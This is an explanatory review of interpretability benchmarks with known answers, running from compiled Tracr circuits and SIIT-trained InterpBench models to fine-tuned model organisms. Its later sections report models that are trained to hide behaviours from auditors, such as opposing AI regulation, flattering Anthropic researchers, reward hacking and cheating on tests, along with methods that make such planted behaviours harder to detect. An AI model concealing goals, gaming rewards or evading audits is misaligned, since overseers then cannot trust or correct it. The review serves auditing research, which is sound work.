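Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. It works in six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph. Here `tokens` leads to `is_x`, `indices` leads to `prevs`, and both lead to `frac_prevs`.
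2. List every value that each sequence could contain. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. Turn each operation into a component. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
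5. Give each sequence its own dimensions in the residual stream. A category takes one dimension for each possible value, and a number takes a single dimension.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The compiled model for the example has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the tokens, their positions and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP reads the token dimensions and writes `is_x`. The second attention layer averages `is_x` over the earlier positions and writes `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing, and are included only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

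An attention head normally spreads its weight smoothly, whereas a RASP selection is all or nothing. Tracr imitates the selection by making the differences between scores very large. A selected position gets a score of 100 and an unselected one gets 0, and the attention weight of each position is proportional to e raised to its score. A marker at the start of every sequence gets 50, so it attracts attention only when the program selects nothing else. At the third position of "x a c x", the program selects three positions, and each gets a weight of

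e¹⁰⁰ / (3e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + e⁰) ≈ 1/3

The head's output is therefore (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, as in the table.

The start marker also lets a transformer count. If the marker and w selected positions have the same attention score, the marker's attention weight is 1/(1 + w). The head passes this weight, x, to an MLP, which computes w = 1/x − 1. With three selected positions, x is 1/4 and the MLP returns 3. A sorting program for lists without duplicates uses this method to count, for each number, how many numbers in the list are no larger. The count gives the number's place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves the number there.

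### TracrBench

Writing enough RASP programs for a benchmark takes a long time because RASP is unlike ordinary programming languages. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 programs and their compiled transformers. Most of the programs contain 3 to 10 functions, but the longest has 43. The largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

Thurnherr and Scheurer first had GPT-4 try to write every program in RASP. Each attempt had to run, agree with a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile into weights. The resulting transformer then had to agree with the program on the same 1,000 inputs. GPT-4 got 49 programs right, and they wrote the rest by hand. In a separate test on 101 of the programs, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 57, mostly the easier ones, with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so most of its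 failures came from difficulty writing RASP rather than from not knowing the algorithm.

### How compiled models differ from trained ones

Most weights and activations in a compiled model are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Every sequence in the program has its own dimensions, so the model has no superposition. These dimensions line up with the coordinates of the residual stream, so anyone can find the value of `is_x` by reading one coordinate.

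Compiled models also have almost no active components outside the planted circuit. In the example, one head and one MLP perform the whole computation, and the two unused layers add nothing to the residual stream. A method could therefore find the circuit by listing every component with non-zero output. This would not work in a trained network, where nearly all components produce some output.

Tracr models also differ from most language models in architecture. Lindner and colleagues left out layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the residual stream before each layer. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds that Tracr relies on absolute positions and on biases in the MLPs, which newer architectures often lack. It instead compiles circuits straight into the weights of a pretrained language model, without any training. This surrounds the planted circuit with natural weights,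 but nobody knows what those weights compute.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Thurnherr and Scheurer consider compiled models suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. They think a method that can interpret a trained transformer should also interpret a much simpler compiled one, so failure on a compiled model counts against the method. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious about drawing that conclusion, because a method might rely on properties that only trained models have. An SAE, for example, is designed to separate overlapping features, and a compiled model has none. Both groups agree that success on compiled models is weak evidence of success on trained ones.

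### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They used a single matrix to translate everything the layers read from and write to the smaller stream, and trained only that matrix. The loss had one term for errors in the final output and another for differences between the layer outputs of the compressed and original models.

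The "fraction of x" model worked almost as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables needed for the answer mostly kept separate dimensions. The dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program only has to distinguish "x" from other tokens. The position variables ended up in overlapping directions, so the compressed model had superposition.

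Compressing the sorting model was less successful as a way to produce ground truth. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled model, even though the training loss penalised differences at every layer. The compiled model stores each number's target place as a category, with one dimension per place, while the compressed model apparently stores it as a single number. If an interpretability method correctly reported this encoding, its report would not match the program's annotations.

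Compression also leaves the model's layout unchanged. Gupta and colleagues note that components whose weights were all zero before compression still have only zero weights afterwards.

### Interchange intervention training

The alternative is to train the circuit into a network that starts with random weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced a method for this, called interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They wanted models that generalise better and are easier to interpret, and tested IIT on images, navigation commands and logical relations between sentences. Other researchers later used IIT to make ground-truth models.

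The experimenter starts with a program H and a network N, and assigns each variable V of the program to a part A of the network. Training uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. Write H(b; V←s) for the program's output on the base when V takes the value it has on the source, and N(b; A←s) for the network's output under the matching intervention. The loss is

L_IIT = Σ Loss( N(b; A←s), H(b; V←s) )

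where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. If the loss reaches zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network for the variables that the experimenter assigned. Since the assignment is fixed before training, nobody can fit a flexible alignment map to the network afterwards.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example with the function AND. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

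and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four inputs. In the program, however, h₁ should carry x₁ and h₂ should carry x₂. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and copy h₁ from the source. The program now has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so its answer is "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so its answer is "false". Of the 32 possible interventions, 6 fail in this way, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. A single training update on this pair raised the weights enough to bring IIA to 100%, and the answers on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

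### The strictness loss

IIT only intervenes on the parts of the network that the experimenter assigned to a variable. Gupta and colleagues use a three-node network to show why this is a problem. The network should compute 3x + 2, and only one node belongs to the planted circuit. That node computes 3x, the other two compute x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three plus 2. The extra nodes cancel out, so the network is always correct. Replacing the planted node's value with its value from a source s gives 3s + 2, which matches the program, so IIA is also perfect. But swapping only the node that computes x changes the output from 3x + 2 to 2x + s + 2, although under the planted ground truth that node should have no effect.

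Gupta and colleagues fixed this with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). It adds a second loss for interventions on a component U outside the circuit:

L_strict = Σ Loss( N(b; U←s), y_b )

Here y_b is the correct output for the base. The loss is zero only if swapping U's value leaves the answer unchanged. A third loss compares the network's ordinary output with y_b to make sure the network still does the task without interventions.

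One training step for the "fraction of x" task shows how the three losses work together. The base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x x c".

1. Interchange. Choose a program variable at random, say `is_x`. On the source, its values are 0, 1, 1, 0. Running the program on the base with these values gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Now run the network on the base while its planted MLP takes the output it had on the source. The loss is the squared difference between the network's answers and those four fractions. Update the weights to reduce it.
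2. Strictness. Choose a component outside the circuit, such as a spare attention head, and give it the output it had on the source. The target is now the correct answer for the base, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Update the weights again.
3. Behaviour. Run the network on the base without any intervention, compare its output with the same target, and update the weights a third time.

Each step uses a batch of 512 pairs. The experimenter also has to choose the weight of the strictness loss. In a trial on four tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that too little weight let outside components affect the answer, while too much made the planted components less accurate. For most of their main models, they set this weight between 0.4 and 1 and the weights of the other two losses to 1. The "fraction of x" model needed a strictness weight of 10.

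### Building InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with SIIT. For 85 of them, the program H is a compiled Tracr model. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying RASP programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The last model implements a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence about Mary and John.

The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. The researchers assigned each head of the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and the remaining heads became the outside components. They matched each MLP to the one in the same layer. In the "fraction of x" model, the planted circuit is the first layer's MLP and one head in the second layer.

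Gupta and colleagues analysed 16 of the Tracr-based models in detail. They trained each model until it reached 100% on held-out inputs for both IIA and strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA), which is the share of interventions on components outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

For the other 69 models, they adopted two changes from *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The first was to add up the three losses and make one update per batch, instead of updating for each loss in turn. This had worked badly before, but succeeded once the optimiser gave less weight to past updates. The second was to intervene on a random half of the components outside the circuit at once. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that if training disturbs these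 components only one at a time, the others could learn to act as backups. Many of these later models have an SIIA just short of 100%. For example, one that counts how often each token occurs scores 99.6%.

### Testing whether the circuit is really there

Gupta and colleagues also measured each component's effect, because scores of 100% on the training objectives are not an independent check. A component's effect is the share of interventions on it that change the model's output. For numerical tasks, they counted only changes of at least 0.05. In models trained with IIT alone, some components outside the circuit had large effects. In the SIIT models, nearly all components outside the circuit had zero effect. The table shows five of the 16 main models.

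| Task | Effect of planted components | Effect of outside components | Effect of outside components when set to zero | Accuracy with all outside components set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1.00 | 0–0.09 | 0–0.43 | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 0.71–0.99 | 0 | 0–1.00 | 53% |
| Copy the input | 0–1.00 | 0–0.01 | 0 | 63% |
| Detect spam keywords | 1.00 | 0 | 0–0.10 | 100% |
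| Classify emojis | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two columns of effects come from interchange interventions, the kind used in training. By this measure, the planted circuits look almost perfect, except that at least one planted component has no effect in the model that copies its input. A discovery method that correctly left out that component would lose points.

The last two columns, however, show that in half of the 16 models, setting some component outside the planted circuit to zero changed the output at least occasionally. The effect was worst in the bracket model, where the median outside component changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

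The strictness loss itself is part of the explanation. It requires only that swapping a component's value between inputs makes no difference, and a component that always adds the same vector meets that requirement. The rest of the network can come to depend on this constant, so removing it causes errors. Consistent with this, most of the outside components with large zero-ablation effects had small outputs that varied little. A constant carries no information about the input, so leaving it out of the circuit is reasonable. But a discovery method that uses zero ablation will report such components, and the experimenter should decide beforehand whether to count these reports as errors. The researchers could not explain a few other outside components, including an MLP in a model that counts words by length.

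Setting all the components outside the planted circuit to their averages should preserve any constants, but with this change the "fraction of x" model gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct one. Only 29% were within 0.1, and 84% were within 0.25, so the errors were large for a number between 0 and 1. One likely reason is that a change of less than 0.05 counts as no effect for a single component, but several such changes add up. The main models were also trained with only one outside component disturbed at a time, so averaging many at once may put the network in a state that never occurred in training. This would cause errors even if the planted circuit were correct. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

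Even so, the planted circuits are much better separated from their surroundings than published ones. In GPT-2 Small, Gupta and colleagues found that components of the circuit for the Mary-and-John task had an average effect of 0.028, compared with 0.009 for components outside it, some of which had larger effects than some inside. This comparison leaves out the first layer's MLP, which had an effect of 0.999 and which the original analysts had not studied.

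### How realistic the trained models are

To check realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their models with small transformers trained normally on the same tasks. For the "fraction of x" task, they compared weight histograms using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Compared with the normally trained model, the SIIT model had a divergence of 0.16 and the compiled model 6.87. They also ran an automated circuit-discovery method at different levels of strictness, ablated whatever it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracy of SIIT models had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models.

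SIIT models are therefore clearly more like trained networks than compiled models are. But the ordinary models here were tiny and performed a single task, so the results do not show that SIIT models resemble language models. Matching histograms are also weak evidence about how the weights work together, since the IIT models, whose circuits were wrong, had histograms at least as close to those of the ordinary models.

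Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their SIIT models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every score was perfect. This could put gradient-based discovery methods at a disadvantage they would not have in ordinary networks. SIIT also plants circuits at the level of whole heads and MLPs. It does not control how a head's computation is divided between determining where it attends and what it copies, so the benchmark cannot be used to score methods on those details.

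### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas the components of a language model take part in many. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to narrow this gap by training several circuits into the same transformer. Of the four circuits they designed by hand, two handle brackets, one removes consecutive duplicates from a list, and one keeps only the first appearance of each token. They first trained each circuit into its own transformer to check that a transformer could implement it, then combined several with SIIT. The circuits used separate attention heads but shared MLPs. The researchers hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

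Every input to the combined model begins with a token that identifies the task. Swapping that token in an interchange intervention can make the model apply one task to another's vocabulary. For example, the output of a bracket-matching program is undefined for the letter "c". Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced tokens outside the task's vocabulary with random ones from within it, which keeps the program's output defined.

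They ran out of time before checking whether the neurons were polysemantic, or whether an SAE could separate the tasks. They also noted that if an SAE failed to find features for the planted tasks, the cause could be the SAE itself, or SIIT might not have produced the intended circuits.

### Construction rules

These experiments suggest several rules for building a ground-truth circuit.

1. **Verify that the model uses the circuit.** SIIT often fails. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied it to 30 more TracrBench programs and kept only the 8 models that passed their check. An experimenter should intervene on components inside and outside the circuit, both singly and in random groups, and repeat the test with a type of ablation that training did not use. Any planted component without an effect should come off the answer list.

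2. **Choose inputs on which interventions matter.** Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a model can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". Swapping a component's value between two such strings rarely changes the correct answer, and training has little to learn from. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built their data from balanced strings and strings that break the rules in different ways. They also warned that some of the early InterpBench tasks do not work as intended and that others are pure memorisation.

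3. **Add unused components.** If the circuit fills the whole model, a method can get a perfect score by reporting everything. Sun and Toneva used SIIT to train the same programs into transformers with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 heads and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. In the larger ones, many components probably play no part in the program. Placing a fixed circuit in models of increasing size also shows how quickly a method's precision falls.

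4. **Vary the difficulty of the circuit.** Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled the components of 84 InterpBench circuits and found an average of only 1.94 per circuit, with a range from 1 to 10. Many of the tasks, such as taking the cube root or sine of each number, need no information from other positions, so a single MLP can do them by lookup. An average score over such a benchmark mostly reflects easy cases. Reporting scores by circuit size avoids this.

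5. **Put several circuits in each model.** A method then has to find the components for one task among others that are active and useful for something else. The answer list has to be specific to each task, because an MLP may belong to one circuit and lie outside another. Some circuits should share components, and the experimenter should check each circuit separately, on inputs from its own task.

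## Planting decision rules in language models by fine-tuning

Transformers trained with SIIT contain known circuits, but they are tiny and each performs one artificial task. A chatbot being audited for a hidden rule has billions of parameters and can also write letters and solve equations. Researchers get closer to that situation by planting a rule in an existing language model through fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples that follow the rule. Unlike with SIIT, they know the rule but not the circuit that carries it out, so they score a method on whether its user can state the rule or predict the model's answers.

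Researchers use the term "model organisms" for these models, after the animals biologists breed for experiments. Two lines of work from 2023 had similar aims. Schwettmann and colleagues' FIND benchmark tested automated interpreters on functions with known definitions. Studies of trojan rediscovery tested whether interpretability tools could help people find triggers planted in image classifiers.

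### Decision trees in a language model

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted random decision trees in 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Each copy answers yes or no about a case described by ten fields. In one of the three scenarios, the question is whether to buy a car described by five fields with two possible values, such as Toyota or BMW, and five numeric fields, such as the price. The other two scenarios are about choosing a film and violating a safety policy.

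A tree of depth 1 checks one field, such as "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier". A tree of depth 3 checks three fields in turn. In the policy scenario, one path through such a tree might lead to "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The deepest trees check four fields.

Zhong and colleagues trained each copy on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 different wordings, then tested it in a wording not used in training. They kept a copy only if it agreed with its tree on more than 95% of new cases. If the rule had been in the prompt instead, a tool might have succeeded by picking up the text of the rule rather than anything the model had learned.

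### Separating the tool from the conversation

A white-box tool uses a model's weights or activations, while a black-box method uses only its inputs and outputs. If an auditor with chat access and a white-box tool finds the rule, the tool may have contributed nothing, because asking the model might have been enough. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they trained 240 models in each of three ways:

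- **Faithful explanations.** The model gives its answer followed by reasons that cite the fields of the planted tree.
- **No explanations.** The training examples contain only "yes" or "no".
- **Unfaithful explanations.** The answer follows the planted tree, but the reasons come from another tree that uses entirely different fields.

To elicit an explanation, they start the model's reply with its own answer and the word "because", and let it continue for ten tokens.

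They also proved a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new case X. For the best possible predictor, adding W raises accuracy by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information, in nats, that W provides about the answer beyond what D, V and X already provide. If a faithful explanation contains the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A tool that provides 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. A real auditor is not the best possible predictor, though, and may do better with a tool only because its output draws attention to a pattern that was already visible in the examples.

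### Which tools beat the black-box baseline

The auditor in Pando consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten cases with the model's answers and writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies this rule to 90 other cases. In most runs GPT-5.1 also receives the output of one tool on the same ten cases:

- The gradient measures how strongly small changes to the words of each field would shift the balance between "yes" and "no".
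- RelP (relevance patching) does the same with a modified gradient, which uses special rules for passing relevance back through the layers.
- The logit lens converts activations at intermediate layers directly into predictions of the next token.
- Token similarity compares activations with the vectors of the input tokens.
- The SAE tool lists the labelled features with the most influence on the answer.
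- Circuit tracing builds a graph of influences between sparse features.

The table gives the average accuracy on new cases for each kind of model. The last column gives the F1 score for naming the fields in the rule, for models trained without explanations.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanations | Faithful | Unfaithful | Field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
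| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Token similarity | 74.6% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 62.4% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Tree voting, without a language model | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

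Only the two gradient tools beat the baseline for all three kinds of model, RelP by 3.7 to 6.4 points and the plain gradient by 2.6 to 2.9. The other four tools ranged from 2.3 points below the baseline to 0.5 above it. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so RelP's lead over the baseline is more certain than the plain gradient's. Asking for an explanation worked better than any white-box tool when explanations were faithful, but made the auditor slightly worse than the baseline when they were unfaithful.

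RelP helped more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. For trees of depth 4, it raised the field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a tree has 15 tests, many with their own thresholds, and ten examples are too few to determine them all.

The tree-voting baseline shows why accuracy alone is weak evidence for a tool. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, the program draws 200,000 candidate trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and lets the rest vote. Without using the model's internals, it comes within a point of the plain gradient in the models without explanations, and within 0.2 points of RelP in the models with unfaithful explanations. It has the advantage of being built on the correct assumption that the rule is a tree. Even so, part of the accuracy that the gradient tools add might come from better use of the ten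 examples. The field scores are stronger evidence, because RelP beats tree voting by about ten points on them.

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues converted each tool's output into an importance score for every field and analyzed why the scores varied. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which field it was and only 2% on whether that field was in the planted rule, so the scores were much the same whatever the rule was. For RelP, the figures were 3% and 56%. RelP's scores separated fields in the rule from the others with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for the gradient and about 0.5, or chance, for the SAE scores. This comparison doesn't depend on how well GPT-5.1 uses the information.

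Two aspects of the design favour gradients. First, every field corresponds to particular words in the prompt, so it is natural to measure a field's importance by adding up the gradient over those words. A rule about a user's intentions would have no such words. Second, the SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a published collection trained on the original Gemma 2 models, so they could not have learned features created by fine-tuning. The result is therefore stronger evidence against off-the-shelf SAEs than against SAEs in general.

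Better use of the same tools improved accuracy only slightly. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, try 78 versions of the auditor over about 25 hours. The best version raised accuracy from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7% on the car models, and from 79.2% to 80.6% on the other scenarios. It still relied on RelP, and the search discarded versions that used SAE features, attention weights and hidden states.

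Some of the trees are simpler than their depth suggests. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the car models. A single field was enough to reproduce every test-case answer for half the depth-2 trees and 2 of the 20 depth-3 trees. One depth-3 tree amounted to "yes if the car is used", and every method they tried predicted it perfectly. The field scores in Pando largely avoid this problem, because a field counts as part of the rule only if changing it alters the answer more than 1% of the time.

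Wang and colleagues also ran the RelP auditor five times on the same depth-3 model. It wrote a different rule almost every time, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over 240 models reduces the effect of this variation, but a comparison based on a few models would need many repeated runs.

### Audits of hidden behaviours

Decision trees are easy to score but unlike the behaviours that auditors worry about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have the hidden objective of exploiting the reward system used in training, then had teams of people audit the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. People cannot repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor.

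AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, such as arguing against AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. One version used only examples of good concealment, and a stricter version, called KTO, also penalised replies that revealed the behaviour.

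The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tools were black-box ones in which another language model wrote many varied prompts. With the most successful tool, which had the target model continue pieces of raw text, 58.0% of audits succeeded.

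White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents with the milder concealment training. The rate hardly changed for models trained on transcripts with the same concealment training, and with KTO, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. One tool, which adds an "honesty" direction to the activations, lowered success across all models to 22.3%. The altered replies often contained false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted effort on them.

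These scores depend on both the tool and the agent using it. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The comparison between tools is also less even than in Pando. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle (a language model trained to describe activations) used 50 fixed, general prompts, whereas the best black-box tools could generate new prompts to follow up on a suspicion.

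A white-box tool can look effective when compared only with chat, even when black-box tools work better. In models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the agent found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the SAE, and 15 of 16 with the best black-box tools.

### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

A planted behaviour can be easier to find than one that a model acquired in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at the middle layer:

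δ_j = average of (h_j, fine-tuned − h_j, original)

The index j is the token's position, and they used only the first five positions. They translated δ_j into tokens, and they also added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and adding the multiple made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. For another model, trained only on number sequences that induce a liking for cats, the top tokens included "cat" and "kitty".

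An AI agent that received the activation differences and could send five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. With the activation differences but no prompts, it did so for 82%. Without the activation differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting in which a model trained only on documents about baking, for example, can lower its loss by encoding "baking" whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ_j with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose for all three models, as expected if the constant signal helps there. On ordinary text, the loss fell for two of the three. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

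A white-box method can therefore succeed on such a model by detecting the subject of the training data, without finding how the behaviour works. This particular shortcut requires comparison with the original model, which the tools in Pando did not use. Pando's models also have few such traces. Wang and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the tokens decoded from the models' activation differences were related to the planted task.

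Fine-tuning damaged the general abilities of Pando's models. Their scores on a test of general conversation averaged 86% of the original model's, and another language model could tell their reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original's about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. A damaged model may produce nothing when asked to explain a decision, which makes black-box methods look worse than they would on an undamaged one.

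### Remedies and their measured effects

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. Minder and colleagues added as many as 80,000 passages of web text to 40,000 documents about false facts. Even one passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade was no higher than the level for naming the broad subject. However, the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

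Later results are less encouraging. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 models with three harmless habits, such as bringing up Italian food whenever the conversation turns to cooking. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder for an activation oracle to identify in two of eight comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four.

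Part of the disagreement may come from the strength of the behaviour. In the earlier experiment, mixing sometimes weakened the behaviour along with its traces, and Szablewski and colleagues removed that effect by matching the models. But strength cannot explain all of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues decoded the activation differences of two of the matched models, both trained on documents about baking, and found that 22.5% of the tokens related to the planted facts without mixing and 25.2% with it.

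Mixing other data into the fine-tuning set can also introduce new signs of tampering. Wang and colleagues planted biases in a medical question-answering model, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Adding general chat data made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons, apparently because the model picked up the chat data's formatting. They advise against adding chat data without a specific reason.

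They recommend a different training objective, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Retraining the 80 car models this way raised their conversation scores to about 94% of the original's and reduced the rate at which another model could recognise their reasoning from about 77% to 55%. The retrained models still followed their trees on at least 95% of cases.

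Their other recommendation is to move the finished model part of the way back towards the original by averaging the weights:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned

In a model biased by patients' age, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but too weak to be useful at 0.6 or below. As q decreased, accuracy on ordinary medical questions rose from 82% to as much as 97% of the original model's. An experimenter can therefore look for the smallest q at which the planted behaviour is still reliable.

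Distillation had the largest measured effect on how easily a white-box tool finds the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues trained ordinary models of a different architecture on chat transcripts written by the models with planted habits. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones, although both kinds showed it about equally often. This is probably because the transcripts are in a normal chatbot style, while the original fine-tuning data were less natural. Adding the habit to the data for an ordinary DPO stage also made it hard to find (10.8% accuracy), but this requires the original training data and far more computation.

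A lower score does not prove that a planted behaviour is more realistic, since nobody knows how easily tools would detect a naturally acquired one. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on models built in several ways, and matching and reporting the strength of the behaviour. The ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the underlying model, so even a large benchmark can mislead if all its models were trained the same way.

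## Testing circuit discovery on known circuits

When a transformer contains a known circuit, an experimenter can count how many of the edges a discovery method selects are correct. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. Most of these tests have compared four methods, which differ in how they decide which edges to keep.

### How the methods choose edges

All four methods compare a normal input with a corrupted one, such as the sentence about Mary and John with other names in it. A small example shows how they can disagree. Suppose two edges carry the signals a and b, and the network's output is

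y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Both signals, and therefore the output, are 1 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one. Either signal alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) removes edges one at a time:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
2. Replace the signal on one edge with its value from the corrupted input, and measure how much the output changes.
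3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, leave the replacement in place for good. Otherwise, restore the edge.
4. Move on to the next edge. The edges that are still intact at the end form the circuit.

In the example, replacing a leaves the output at 1, so ACDC removes that edge. Replacing b as well would lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If ACDC had tested b first, it would have kept a instead.

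Subnetwork probing (SP) learns what to keep. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which controls how much of its normal signal passes through. Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to minimise

output error + λ · (sum of the mask values)

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. The original version masks whole components (node SP), and a later version masks individual edges (edge SP). In the example, one edge is enough to produce the correct output and a second only adds to the penalty, so edge SP should keep only a or only b, depending on where training starts.

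Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once:

score = (e_corrupted − e_normal) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the signal on the edge and L is a measure of the output. The first factor is how much the signal would change, and the second is how strongly the output responds to a small change. EAP needs two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient calculation for all the edges, while ACDC runs the model again for every edge. The estimate is poor if the output does not change linearly with the signal. In the example, a + b = 2 on the normal input, where the ReLU is flat, so both gradients are zero and EAP discards both edges.

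EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted input and the normal one. In the example, the output rises with the signals over the first half of that path and is flat over the second half, so the average gradient is ½. Each edge scores (0 − 1) · ½ = −½, and EAP-IG keeps both edges. The two scores add up to the true change of −1. In a large network, each edge's score is still an estimate.

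If the experimenter had planted both edges, EAP-IG would get a perfect score, ACDC and edge SP would find half the circuit, and EAP would find none of it. If the experimenter had planted only a and regarded b as a backup, EAP-IG would have one false positive. Each method's score therefore depends partly on whether the answer list includes redundant edges.

### Early tests on compiled models

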